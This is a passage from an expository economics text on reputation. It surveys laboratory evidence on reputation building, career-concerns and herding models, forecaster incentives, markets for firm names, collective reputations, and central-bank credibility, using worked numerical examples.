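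Schmidt's results also contain the best evidence in favour of the theory. He tried a rival model in which each type of player mixes actions with fixed probabilities and ignores everything that has happened. It fitted much worse than the models with inflated priors, so players were clearly responding to the record and to the time left. They also came closer to equilibrium with practice. In the sessions without honest borrowers, the estimated error rate fell from 0.48 in the first third to 0.19 in the last. (At a rate of 0.19, players would do something other than what they intended in about one decision in ten.)

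Lenders might reasonably lend occasionally after a default if they thought borrowers could default by mistake, just as a creditor may excuse a missing cheque from a customer with a good record. Schmidt worked out an equilibrium in which everyone expects such mistakes. With error rates and priors fitted to Camerer and Weigelt's sessions with 33 per cent honest borrowers, a default on the first loan lowers the borrower's reputation from 0.44 to 0.26, and the next lender still intends to lend 29 per cent of the time.

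This kind of reputation is more forgiving than Kreps and Wilson's, and probably more familiar. But when Schmidt tested his models against a more general one, he rejected this version, which includes expected accidents, in 11 of 15 sessions, and the simpler homemade prior in only 4.

### Price wars in the laboratory

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the chain-store game directly in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*. One monopolist faced eight different entrants in turn. Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, whether or not the experimenters had included any strong monopolists.

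The sessions without strong monopolists come closest to Selten's original paradox. Players ignored backward induction, as he expected real people to do. They may still have doubted that every monopolist would act like a weak one, because an experimenter can pay every monopolist as a weak one but cannot make it common knowledge that all of them will act that way. Milgrom and Roberts showed that fighting entry can be profitable even when the only doubt is about what someone else believes.

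Jung and colleagues nevertheless rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model and also found important departures from more general sequential equilibrium models. Schmidt notes that a homemade prior would not explain these departures. The experiment thus supports the theory's claim that people fight now to deter entry later more than its account of when people fight and enter.

The theory may fit poorly partly because people do not randomise as it requires. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports chain-store and buyer–seller experiments that compared a series of short-run opponents with a single long-run one. Reputation building should be the same in both cases in sequential equilibrium, but long-run opponents challenged the reputation builder significantly more often.

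The proposed explanation is that reputation builders were more predictable than the equilibrium requires. Their past behaviour was therefore a better guide to their future behaviour, which made it more valuable to learn how they would respond to a challenge. A one-time entrant who challenges a store risks a price war, while later entrants get most of the benefit of what he learns. An entrant who will face the same store again has more reason to challenge it because he can use what he learns himself.

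This result also matters for comparing the lending experiments, since Neral and Ochs used one long-run lender and Camerer and Weigelt used eight. It suggests that a firm may find it harder to bluff a regular rival than a series of strangers, which the basic chain-store model does not predict.

### Cooperation between partners and strangers

In the prisoner's dilemma, people may cooperate because they want a reputation or because they like cooperating. James Andreoni and John Miller tried to separate these motives in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Some subjects played repeated games with the same partner, while others changed partners every round and so could not build a reputation. In other treatments, the experimenters varied the chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat, the commitment type in Kreps and colleagues' model.

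Subjects cooperated significantly more in the repeated games than in the single-round ones, and more in early rounds than in late ones. Both findings fit the reputation model, which Andreoni and Miller judged a good predictor of behaviour. But subjects who changed partners also cooperated at a steady rate, and still did so after 200 rounds, when any confusion about the game would probably have worn off. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people were altruistic and that the reputations were "well-deserved".

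If some people like to cooperate, selfish players have a reason to imitate them, so social preferences and reputation can together produce cooperation. The finding also partly explains homemade priors, since lenders who expect some honesty from borrowers with ordinary payoffs may be right.

The evidence is weaker for individual players than for averages. In a similar experiment in 1996, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross found that only 25 per cent of subjects played in a way consistent with reputation building. They also observed more cooperation over the course of the game than Kreps and colleagues' model predicts, though they thought a different choice of commitment type might explain this. Average cooperation can therefore fall smoothly towards the end of the game even when subjects play in different ways and most do not follow the equilibrium.

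Reputation building in this game depends on people who respond to defection, not on unconditional altruists. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) report in *Building rational cooperation* that experiments consistently find such people, as well as others who always cooperate or always defect. They call the first group conditional cooperators because its members cooperate if the other player is likely enough to do the same.

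In Andreoni and Samuelson's model, each player has a threshold α and prefers to cooperate when the probability that the other player will cooperate is above α. Players with α below 0 always prefer to cooperate, and those with α above 1 always prefer to defect. If α is uniformly distributed between −1/2 and 3/2, a quarter of players always cooperate, a quarter always defect and the other half are conditional cooperators. In the only equilibrium of a single round, half the players cooperate. If everyone expects this, players with α below 1/2 want to cooperate, and they make up half the population.

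When the same two players meet twice, cooperating in the first round makes a player look more cooperative, which encourages the other to cooperate in the second. Andreoni and Samuelson keep the total stakes fixed and vary the share, λ, that falls in the second round. If players followed only their tastes, λ would not affect first-round cooperation because, by assumption, scaling all the payoffs in a round does not change people's choices. If players also build reputations, first-round cooperation should increase with λ, since a good impression is worth more when the later stakes are higher.

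A higher λ also makes the impression less reliable. If the first round is played for pennies and the second for pounds, a player who intends to defect later will readily cooperate first. The model predicts that mutual cooperation in the first round leads to mutual cooperation in the second when λ is low, but that above some level of λ, one or both players become increasingly likely to defect after cooperating. The players' total earnings should therefore be highest when the first round is smaller than the second but still large enough for cooperation in it to be informative.

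The experiment confirmed that it is best to start small. Andreoni and Samuelson find that earnings are highest when the second-round stakes are one and a half to two times those of the first. They also mention an experiment by Binmore and colleagues in which people were more likely to trust a randomly chosen opponent with a large sum if they had risked smaller ones first.

The result is useful beyond the prisoner's dilemma because people can often choose to start with low stakes. An employer with a new team, for example, can assign modest tasks first and important ones later. But the model had only two rounds and the stakes grew by a set amount, so the experiment does not show how fast to raise them over a long relationship.

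### Learning and teaching

All the models so far assume that people reason about types and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. But an entrant might stay out simply because entering went badly last time. In *Sophisticated EWA Learning*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000) built a theory of reputation on this idea. In their model, some players adapt to experience and become more likely to repeat strategies that have paid off. Others look ahead and realise that their opponents are learning. A far-sighted chain store will then fight early entrants to teach later ones to stay out.

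This "strategic teaching" produces much the same behaviour as a reputation in the Kreps–Wilson sense, but the store does not have to convince anyone that it prefers price wars. Camerer and colleagues estimated the model on data from repeated chain-store games and found that it predicted behaviour better than the type-based theory on four measures. This was a considerable change of emphasis for Camerer, who had helped make the case for sequential equilibrium twelve years earlier.

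*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) made a larger comparison, with a closer result, using 28 sessions of eight-period games and about 25,000 observations. The experimenters first measured the proportion of honest or aggressive players in one-shot games, so that they would not be choosing it to suit the data. They then compared the teaching model with a quantal-response equilibrium, in which players hold correct beliefs but make mistakes, and make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff.

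The teaching model fitted "modestly better" than the equilibrium model, and both predicted much more accurately than chance. The difference is small enough that either model could explain the behavior, especially as the equilibrium model already allows for mistakes. Most players were sophisticated, meaning that they anticipated how others would learn, and they became more so with experience.

*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* also reports what players said they expected to happen. Their stated beliefs were extremely accurate and did not show the overconfidence that many psychological studies have found. This favours the equilibrium approach, which assumes that people anticipate each other correctly. However, the stated beliefs were only weakly related to the beliefs implied by the models, so a model can predict behaviour fairly well and still misdescribe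 how people think.

Much of the trouble with the original theory may come from its assumption that players follow the equilibrium exactly. Schmidt describes a 1992 experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey on the centipede game, in which players choose whether to stop or continue, and which Rosenthal used to question backward induction. Their model included both hidden types and errors in play, and the data supported it, although players' beliefs were biased in much the same way as a homemade prior. Errors and altruists together therefore account for behaviour that neither Selten's logic nor error-free equilibrium play explains.

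In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho later combined the rival accounts further. Some of their short-run players learn from experience, while some long-run players teach and others think only about the current period. All players make mistakes. The model includes a form of quantal-response equilibrium as a special case, so researchers can estimate how much learning adds to the equilibrium explanation.

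## Managers and experts who want to look able

In most of the models so far, a player knows its own type and the others try to infer it. But a young manager may know no more about her ability than her employers do. She still wants them to think highly of her, because her future pay depends on it. Economists call such incentives career concerns, and Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) provides the standard model.

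### Working to raise an estimate

The manager's output in period t is

y_t = η + a_t + ε_t,

where η is her ability, a_t is her effort and ε_t is luck, which averages zero. She and her employers start with the same beliefs about η. Everyone sees her output, but only she sees her effort. Employers compete to hire her, so at the start of each period they pay her the output they expect, which is their current estimate of her ability plus the effort they think she will make. This period's effort therefore cannot affect this period's pay.

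A manager's output affects her later pay because employers use it to estimate her ability. They subtract the effort they expected of her from her output and treat the rest as evidence of ability. They then average this evidence with their old estimate, weighting each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Suppose the initial belief and each observation are equally precise. After one period, the initial belief and the first observation each count for half of the estimate. After two periods, the initial belief and the two observations each count for a third.

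An extra unit of output in the first period thus raises her pay by 1/2 in the second period, 1/3 in the third, 1/4 in the fourth and so on. With δ = 0.9, this is worth

δ/2 + δ²/3 + δ³/4 + … ≈ 1.56.

By the tenth period, employers have so much evidence that one more observation counts for only 1/11 of their next estimate. An extra unit is then worth

δ/11 + δ²/12 + δ³/13 + … ≈ 0.53.

For other precisions, the return in period t is the sum of δ^(s−t) h_ε/h_s over all later periods s, where h_ε is the precision of one observation and h_s is the precision of employers' belief at the start of period s. This formula comes from Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018). The formula in Holmström's article starts the sum one period too early, so it wrongly counts an effect of effort on pay that employers have already fixed. It would give 2.56 and 0.63.

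The manager works until the marginal cost of effort equals its return to her. A unit of effort produces one unit of output, so her effort is efficient when that return is 1.

| Period | Weight of this period's output in the next estimate | Return to a unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 1/21 | 0.32 |

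If effort a costs the manager a²/2, her effort in each period equals the return in the table. Output minus the cost of effort is highest when a = 1, where it exceeds her ability by 0.5. She works harder than this for the first three periods and less hard from then on, so output minus the cost of effort is 0.16 below its maximum in the first period and 0.11 below it in the tenth.

Employers expect the early overwork. They know that a beginner will make an effort of 1.56, so they subtract 1.56 from her output, and on average they estimate her ability correctly. She would be better off if she could promise to make an effort of only 1 and be believed. But if she simply made that effort, her output would be 0.56 lower than employers expected. They would attribute the shortfall to lower ability and cut their estimate by 0.28. Economists call this signal jamming. The manager works to distort the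 evidence about her ability, and she has to continue because employers allow for the distortion.

### Ability that changes

If ability is fixed, employers eventually learn it and the incentive to work disappears. Holmström therefore also considers ability that changes slightly at random every period. Old evidence then goes out of date, so employers never become certain.

In the long run, employers put a constant weight k on the latest output and 1 − k on their previous estimate. An extra unit of output raises the next estimate by k, the one after by k(1 − k), and so on, so the return to effort is

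δk / (1 − δ(1 − k)).

If the change in ability each period has the same variance as luck, k is 0.62 and the return stays at 0.85 when δ is 0.9. If the variance of that change is only a hundredth of luck's, k is 0.10 and the return is 0.46 at the same δ. The return is always below 1, so an established manager works less than is efficient. It approaches 1 as she becomes more patient. Occasionally replacing a firm with an unseen successor keeps reputations alive for the same reason.

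In other respects, career concerns work differently from the models with commitment types. The normal firm in the product-choice game knows that it is normal and profits from being mistaken for a committed firm. Holmström's manager knows no more about her ability than employers do, and she has no fixed type to imitate. Employers do not overrate her on average, so she has no payoff guarantee like that of a patient firm. Her incentive to work also depends directly on how much employers still have to learn about her ability. If their initial belief is ten times as precise as one observation, the return to effort in the first period is only 0.53, and if it is a hundred times as precise, about 0.08.

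### Managers who follow each other

The wish to look able can make managers work too hard, but the extra effort still produces something. The same wish can also make them choose investments badly. *Managerial Incentive Problems* argues that this happens because the manager cares about the value of her career while the firm cares about its financial returns, and the two may be only weakly related.

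Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. Suppose, for example, that half of all managers are able, but nobody knows which. An able manager's private information about an investment is right 90 per cent of the time and an unable manager's is right half the time, so a manager's information is right 70 per cent of the time on average. The investment has a 60 per cent chance of success. It earns 1 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above two thirds. Employers eventually find out whether the investment was good, even if a manager turned it down.

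The first manager receives good news, which raises the chance of success to 78 per cent, and she invests. The second receives bad news, which cancels out the first manager's good news and returns the chance to 60 per cent. He should decline, because the investment would lose 0.2 on average.

If employers thought the manager was following his own information, they would judge him by whether he turned out to be right. Being right would raise their estimate of the probability that he is able from 50 to 64 per cent, and being wrong would lower it to 17 per cent. Since the investment is still more likely to succeed than to fail, his expected reputation would be 45 per cent if he invests and 36 per cent if he declines. A manager who cares mainly about his reputation therefore invests regardless of his own information.

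Employers can work this out, so they learn nothing about the second manager when he invests, and his reputation stays at 50 per cent. Declining would reveal his bad news and reduce his reputation to 36 per cent on average. The third manager learns nothing from the second and is in the same position, so one piece of good news can start a long run of bad investments.

Scharfstein and Stein also assume that able managers' signals are correlated, which Moreno de Barreda (2011) identifies in *Reputational Herding* as their key assumption. Able managers each see part of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise, so agreeing with a colleague is itself a sign of ability. If both turn out to be wrong, employers may blame a surprise that would have misled any able manager.

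Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, argued that herding does not need this correlation except in degenerate cases. The example above has no such correlation. It would matter there if the initial chance of success were exactly one half, because without it the second manager would be indifferent between investing and declining.

### Forecasters who shade their forecasts

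An expert may play safe even when there is nobody to copy. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies forecasters who want clients to think they have good information. Clients compare each forecast with what happens.

Suppose everyone initially expects growth of 2 per cent, and a forecaster receives a private signal of 4 per cent. If the two are equally precise, her honest forecast is 3 per cent. Clients who expect honesty can infer from a forecast of 3 that her signal was 4, and will later judge her ability by how close that signal was to the truth. But she herself expects growth of 3 per cent, so a signal of 3 would probably look more accurate than a signal of 4. She therefore pretends that her signal was 3 and publishes a forecast of 2.5, because a forecast further from what everyone expects would look too much like the result of bad information.

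This shading only works on naive clients. Clients who expected it would correct for it, and the expert would then want to shade further. In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is impossible in almost all situations of this kind, and that experts can credibly pass on only part of what they know.

In the growth example, there is an equilibrium in which the forecaster reveals only whether her signal was above or below 2 per cent. If the initial uncertainty about growth has a standard deviation of one percentage point, clients interpret these two messages as forecasts of about 2.56 and 1.44 per cent. Neither forecast is biased, but the average squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for honest forecasts and 1 for no forecast. The forecaster gains nothing from withholding this information, since her reputation does not change on average.

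The result changes if forecasters know how good they are. Able forecasters have more reason to depart from the general view, so an expert may exaggerate her forecast to look able if clients expect her to report it honestly. Forecasters may also exaggerate if they compete for a prize that goes to whoever is closest. A forecast far from the average is less likely to be right, but if it is, fewer rivals will share the prize.

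Evidence from published forecasts is mixed. Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes because forecasters cannot foresee everything, so low variation is not in itself a sign of herding, though newspapers often treat it as one. A better test is whether a forecast helps to predict its own error. High forecasts would be too low on average if forecasters shaded them and too high if they exaggerated, while honest forecasts would show no pattern. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies by Zitzewitz (2001) and by Bernhardt and colleagues (2006) that found a strong association between high forecasts and overestimates. This fits the theory of contests and counts against simple shading.

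Ottaviani and Sørensen also looked at *Business Week*'s annual survey of American growth forecasts from 1972 to 2004. Forecasters disagreed somewhat more in years that were hard to predict. When the average forecast missed by one percentage point more, the standard deviation of the individual forecasts was about 0.105 points higher (standard error 0.058). Honest forecasters with private information would also disagree more in such years, so one cannot tell from this result whether reputation affected what they published.

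Experimenters can observe the private information directly. In the laboratory study *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2023), reporters often misreported what they knew even when honesty could have been an equilibrium. Evaluators had trouble learning how reporters behaved, and they gave accuracy more weight when misreporting was more likely, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. When computers replaced the human evaluators, reporters learned to respond well to them, and told the truth if the outcome was very uncertain and the computer treated reports as truthful. Part of the misreporting may therefore come from confusion about how others will judge a report.

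### When seeing the decision does harm

Prat (2005) shows in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that closer observation can make these problems worse. The effect depends on whether employers see only how a decision turned out or also what the decision was.

Prat's main example could describe a company director who decides on takeovers. Half of the possible takeovers are good and half are bad. Half of all directors are able, but neither the directors nor the shareholders know which ones. An able director always recognises a good takeover but can only guess about a bad one. The others guess every time.

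Suppose shareholders learn only whether the director's decision was right. The probability that she is able rises to 3/5 after a right decision and falls to 1/3 after a wrong one. She therefore follows her own judgement, which is right 5/8 of the time.

Now suppose shareholders also see whether she bought the company. If they expected her to follow her judgement, they would assign the following probabilities to her being able.

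| | Takeover was good | Takeover was bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Director buys** | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **Director declines** | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying never looks worse than declining and sometimes looks much better, because only a director who lacks ability would miss a good takeover. The director therefore buys even when she thinks she shouldn't. Her decisions are now right only half the time, and shareholders no longer learn anything about her ability.

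This happens only if one decision is much more typical of able people than the other. If able directors also recognised at least three quarters of the bad takeovers, a director would have no reputational reason to go against her judgement. Letting shareholders see her decisions would then do no harm and would help them assess her. Prat's result differs from earlier arguments for secrecy in career-concerns models, where observing more makes people work less but reveals more about their ability. In Prat's model, seeing the director's decisions makes those decisions worse and also reveals less about her ability.

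Once the director has decided, shareholders would always like to know what she did, so they need a rule that stops them from looking. Prat also finds that decisions can be disclosed more openly when their results are easier to observe, because the fear of being proved wrong discourages conformity. This supports keeping a decision secret until its results begin to appear. Prat notes that more than thirty countries had open-government codes at the time, and all of them allowed some secrecy while a decision was still in progress.

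Prat cites a 1992 study by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, which found signs that American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds. This is surprising because company treasurers monitor pension funds closely, while mutual funds have many small investors who mostly look at annual returns. Pension fund managers have to explain their strategy to the treasurers, which may push them towards strategies that sound sensible. But the two kinds of fund also have different clients, who choose managers in different ways, so the gap may have other causes.

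## Company names that outlive their owners

A manager close to retirement has little reason to impress employers she will soon leave, but a business owner who can sell her firm's name when she retires still has reason to protect its reputation. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture And Economic Theory*, showed how such sales can keep a series of short-term owners honest, even though none of them stays long enough to need a reputation of her own.

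Kreps used a trust game with the same payoffs as the purchase game described earlier. A trusted seller earns 1 by honouring the customer's trust and 2 by abusing it. A seller who stays in business forever will honour trust if δ is at least 1/2 and customers would never return after an abuse, but a seller in business for only one period will abuse it.

Now suppose each owner buys a name for a price p, uses it for one period and then sells it to the next owner for the same price. Customers trust a name only if no owner has ever abused trust under it, so abuse makes the name worthless. An owner who honours trust earns −p + 1 + p = 1, and one who abuses it earns 2 − p. She therefore honours trust if p is at least 1, because the name acts as a deposit that she loses if she abuses it.

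If the owner has to wait a period for the proceeds from selling the name, the price must be at least 1/δ. No newcomer will pay more than 1/(1 − δ), because above that price even an honest owner would lose money. With δ = 0.9, any price between 1.11 and 10 works. A suitable price exists only if δ is at least 1/2, so a chain of short-lived owners needs the same patience as one owner who stays for ever.

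This is reputation in the interpretive sense. The name is valuable only because everyone expects later customers and owners to value it. In another equilibrium, nobody trusts any seller and names are worthless. A long clean record is no better than a short one. The arrangement unravels if everyone knows who the last owner will be, since she will have nobody to sell to.

### Why names must change hands

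Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, avoided these problems by assuming that owners differ in ability and that customers do not see names change hands. Names then have value because they carry information about who might own them, and owners trade them even in a market with a known end.

Suppose half of all builders are good and succeed at 80 per cent of jobs, while the others succeed at 40 per cent. Customers pay a price equal to the chance of success they expect. After one job, half the builders retire and newcomers replace them, and half the newcomers are good.

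A newcomer with a new name can charge 0.6. If names were never sold, a builder with one success would be good with probability 2/3 and could charge 0.667. A newcomer who secretly took over a successful name would therefore gain 0.067 and would be willing to pay a retiring builder for it, so there cannot be an equilibrium in which names are never sold.

Once customers expect trade, they trust successful names less. If good and bad newcomers are equally likely to buy them, the price of a job under such a name falls to 0.633, and the name itself sells for 0.033. (This assumes that builders who failed keep their names. If they can start again under new ones, customers become warier of new names, and an old name with a success is worth more.)

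*The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) extends the argument to sellers who can choose how hard to work. Successful names must be worth something, because if they were worthless, opportunists would make no effort. A success would then be a clearer sign of a good seller, and customers would pay more for successful names. Tadelis finds that being able to sell their names gives old owners the same incentive to work as young ones, which solves the retirement problem.

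Tadelis proved in 1999 that the market for names has no equilibrium in which only good types buy good names. Intuitively, if customers were confident that a name belonged to a good seller, they would blame a failure on bad luck, so a bad seller could buy the name and profit from it for some time. A good seller would be more likely to preserve the name, but she also needs it less, because she can probably build a good record of her own. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, Tadelis again found that better sellers cannot separate themselves by buying better names, although the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

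In Tadelis's model with effort, letting customers see the sale can reduce the total gains from trade. But *Observable Reputation Trading* describes a market in which a reputation can be sold openly. Customers there learn an owner's type through experience and may leave when the business changes hands. In equilibrium, good newcomers buy from good owners and keep the most valuable customers.

Even hidden trade may not benefit sellers overall. In the builders' example, a successful builder who stays in business earns 0.033 less per job because customers suspect that she might be a newcomer, while one who retires gains 0.033 from the sale. Trade only moves part of the reward for success from her working life to her retirement. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, found that this delay makes all sellers worse off if they discount the future. The delay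 also typically reduces entry, and when entry is expensive, banning trademark sales would increase welfare. Filipovich (2000) studied several economies in which trade in names did not improve quality and could lower it.

### Proving that a firm is not inept

In the product-choice game, a normal firm works hard so that customers will take it for a committed one. In *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be* (Mailath and Samuelson 1998), the commitment type is instead an inept firm that can exert only low effort, and a competent firm works hard to show that it is different. The honest mechanic also wanted to distinguish himself from a bad type, but he had to do the wrong repair to show the difference, whereas the competent firm shows it by giving customers what they want.

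A firm's jobs are worth £1,000 to a customer if they turn out well and nothing otherwise. High effort succeeds 90 per cent of the time and low effort 30 per cent. The firm's reputation is now the probability that it is competent, and customers pay what they expect the job to be worth. If they expect competent firms to work hard, a firm with a reputation of 0.5 can charge £600. After each job, the firm has a 10 per cent chance of changing owners. Customers don't see the change, and half of the new owners are competent.

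At a reputation of 0.5, a good job raises the next price to £735 and a bad one lowers it to about £398. At very low or very high reputations, a single result changes the price less. The effect is smallest, about £79, at the lowest reputation the firm can reach. For a firm with δ = 0.99, that is enough to justify high effort at every reputation if the effort costs no more than about £42.

Unseen changes of owner are essential here, as they were earlier for lasting reputations. Without them, a successful firm's reputation could rise to 0.999, where doing a bad job instead of a good one would lower its next price by only about £4. The firm would stop working hard, and customers would realise this and pay no more than they would pay an inept firm. A high reputation would then be worth nothing, so the firm would have no reason to build one. As Wolitzky points out, Holmström's young managers still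 work hard in the same situation, because an able manager who makes no effort is still more productive than a less able one, whereas a competent firm that makes no effort is no better than an inept one.

Mailath and Samuelson prove only that an equilibrium with constant high effort exists when the cost of effort is low enough. Even with new owners, there is another equilibrium in which firms never exert high effort and customers never expect them to.

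### Who buys the best names

Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (1998) lets potential owners compete for a firm's name when the firm leaves the market. The next table uses the same numbers to compare what a competent buyer and an inept buyer could each expect to charge for their second job.

| Reputation of the name | Price of the first job | Expected next price, competent owner | Expected next price, inept owner | Difference |
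|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £360 | £452 | £376 | £76 |
| 0.5 | £600 | £701 | £499 | £202 |
| 0.9 | £840 | £829 | £699 | £130 |

A competent owner and an inept one charge the same for the first job under a newly bought name, since customers do not know that it has changed hands. After that, competence makes the most difference when the name is average, because customers are most uncertain about such a name and revise their opinion of it most after each job. Competent newcomers can therefore outbid inept ones most easily for average names.

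An excellent name holds its value fairly well for a while, even under an inept owner. Inept firms therefore find it profitable to buy excellent names and run them down, or to buy poor names, for which competence would also make less difference. The table leaves out how customers would react to this pattern, which would be to trust the best names somewhat less. The pattern is only a tendency, but it means that a spotless record is least reliable just after the owner has had a chance to sell.

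### Plumbers with new names

A firm with a bad record can abandon its name. If a new name costs nothing, the firm will do this as soon as customers trust it less than they trust newcomers. Customers will then be suspicious of newcomers, because some of them are failed firms under new names.

*Names and Reputations* (McDevitt, 2011) studies residential plumbing firms, whose customers often know little about a firm beyond its name. Firms whose record of complaints was one standard deviation above the mean were 133.2 per cent more likely to change their names than the average firm. *Entrants' Reputation and Industry Dynamics* reports that about 8 per cent of the plumbing firms McDevitt studied in Illinois changed names within a year, which would put the chance for firms with that many complaints at roughly 19 per cent. The same article cites a rate of about 0.5 per cent a year for companies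 listed on American stock exchanges between 1925 and 2000.

Firms with longer records were less likely to change their names or close, as one would expect if a long record is a valuable asset. Firms that had invested more in advertising and the like were more likely to change their names than to close. McDevitt's data are observational and show only an association. A new owner, for example, might inherit complaints and want a new name for other reasons. But one would expect this pattern if firms were hiding bad records.

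A name can also reveal something about a firm even when no record is attached to it. In *"A" Business by Any Other Name* (2014), McDevitt found that the average plumbing firm whose name began with A or a number received five times more complaints than other firms and charged higher prices. These names were more common in large markets. McDevitt explains this with a model in which some customers search less than others, so a low-quality firm can do well by appearing near the top of a directory. An earlier version of the study also found that firms using several names to hide their reputations gave worse service.

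### What an established name is worth on eBay

The value of a name is hard to measure from ordinary sales, because sellers with good records may also offer better goods or describe them better. To solve this problem, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with an established dealer in vintage postcards, who sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual identity and the other under new identities he also controlled. Buyers were willing to pay more to the established identity, by 8.1 per cent of the selling price.

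Since the same person sold similar goods in both cases, the gap measures what buyers would pay for the record itself. This estimate comes from only one dealer and one kind of collectable, and buyers might care more about the record when they have more money at risk.

In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared fairly new identities with and without negative feedback. One or two negative ratings did not affect the price, even though these sellers had few positive ones. This result surprised the researchers and does not fit models in which one lapse destroys a reputation. If buyers ignore a few early complaints, a new seller has little reason to change its name because of them. The plumbers' behaviour suggests that larger numbers of complaints do matter, though the two markets are very different.

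### Suspicion inherited from predecessors

People often judge a person by the group she belongs to, because they know more about the group than about her. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models a group whose members' records outsiders can only partly see. Some members are always honest, some always cheat, and others behave well only when it benefits them. Outsiders can't easily tell new members from old ones, so new members inherit whatever suspicion their predecessors earned.

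A group may remain corrupt long after the people who first caused the trouble have left. Suppose a scandal implicates every member of a trade, a tenth of the members are replaced each year, and customers will give the trade important work only if at least half its members are honest. If every newcomer behaved honestly, the guilty would make up less than half of the trade in the seventh year.

But a newcomer who joins just after the scandal would have to wait years for important work, and would have only about an even chance of still being in the trade when it came. Meanwhile, customers would treat her as one of the guilty. If honesty costs her much on the minor jobs she can get, she does better to cheat. Most newcomers then acquire guilty records of their own, so customers are still right to distrust the trade after all the original offenders have gone. (Tirole's model is more detailed than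 this example, but the trap is the same.)

An identical group that never had the scandal could remain honest, because outsiders would trust its newcomers from the start, giving them something to lose. In Tirole's model, a short campaign against corruption may therefore fail where a longer one would succeed, because the campaign has to last until enough members have clean records for outsiders to trust the group again.

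A group has some ways to protect its name that a lone trader lacks. *Sustaining Group Reputation* identifies two: members can share information about each other and punish those who cheat outsiders. Both make members less likely to lose their customers' trust because of another member's misconduct.

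## Central banks and sovereign borrowers

A central-bank governor who takes office after years of high inflation has to overcome suspicion that her predecessors earned. Her promises are hard to believe because she could gain by breaking them. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but not the best to carry out once people have relied on the announcement.

*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) gave the standard example. Unexpected inflation can raise output by reducing the real value of wages that firms have already agreed to pay. It also reduces the real value of government debt. With about $1 trillion of American public debt in 1981, each unexpected percentage point of inflation saved the government about $10 billion.

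The policymaker's cost in each period is

aπ²/2 − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. Suppose a is 1, b is 4 and inflation is in per cent. Once people have formed their expectations, the policymaker does best to choose inflation of b/a, or 4 per cent. Wage-setters know this and build 4 per cent into their wages, so there is no surprise and no extra output, and the policymaker's cost is 8. With a binding commitment to zero inflation, the cost would be 0. But if people expected zero, the policymaker could gain 8 by choosing 4 per cent.

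Barro and Gordon first tried to solve this problem with repeated play. In their model, people who see a broken promise expect the high rate for one period and then trust the policymaker again. This cannot sustain zero inflation, because the policymaker gains 8 today by cheating, and the loss in the next period is worth only 8δ today. The lowest sustainable rate is 4(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is 0.21 per cent if δ is 0.9 and 1.33 per cent if δ is 0.5.

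This is reputation in the interpretive sense. *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy* (Rogoff, 1986) points out that longer or harsher punishments would support other inflation rates, and that nobody had explained why a whole economy would settle on a good equilibrium. The arrangement also unravels if the policymaker's term has a known end.

### Wage-setters as entrants

*Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1984) avoids the problem of the known final period by applying Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model. Wage-setters take the place of entrants and are unsure whether the policymaker is tough or weak.

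The next table gives a weak policymaker's payoffs, using the costs above divided by 8. Low inflation is zero and high inflation is 4 per cent. Wage-setters only want to forecast inflation correctly.

| | Wage-setters expect low inflation | Wage-setters expect high inflation |
|---|---|---|
| **Policymaker keeps inflation low** | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **Policymaker inflates** | 1, −1 | −1, 0 |

Demanding wages that assume high inflation is like entering the store's market, and keeping inflation low anyway is like fighting the entrant. Unlike the store, which is tempted to give in only when someone enters, a weak policymaker is tempted to inflate even when wages assume low inflation. Adding 2 to each of the weak policymaker's payoffs gives the firm's payoffs in the product-choice game.

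Suppose the policymaker serves four years, does not discount the future, and is tough with probability 0.05. A tough policymaker always keeps inflation low. Keeping inflation low reduces a weak policymaker's payoff that year by 1, whatever wage-setters expect. Its payoff the next year is 2 higher if wage-setters then expect low inflation instead of high. It is therefore willing to randomise between low and high inflation if keeping inflation low gives it an even chance that wage-setters will expect low inflation next year. The table shows the equilibrium as long as inflation stays low.

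| Year | Reputation for toughness | Chance that a weak policymaker keeps inflation low | Overall chance of low inflation | Chance that wage-setters expect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

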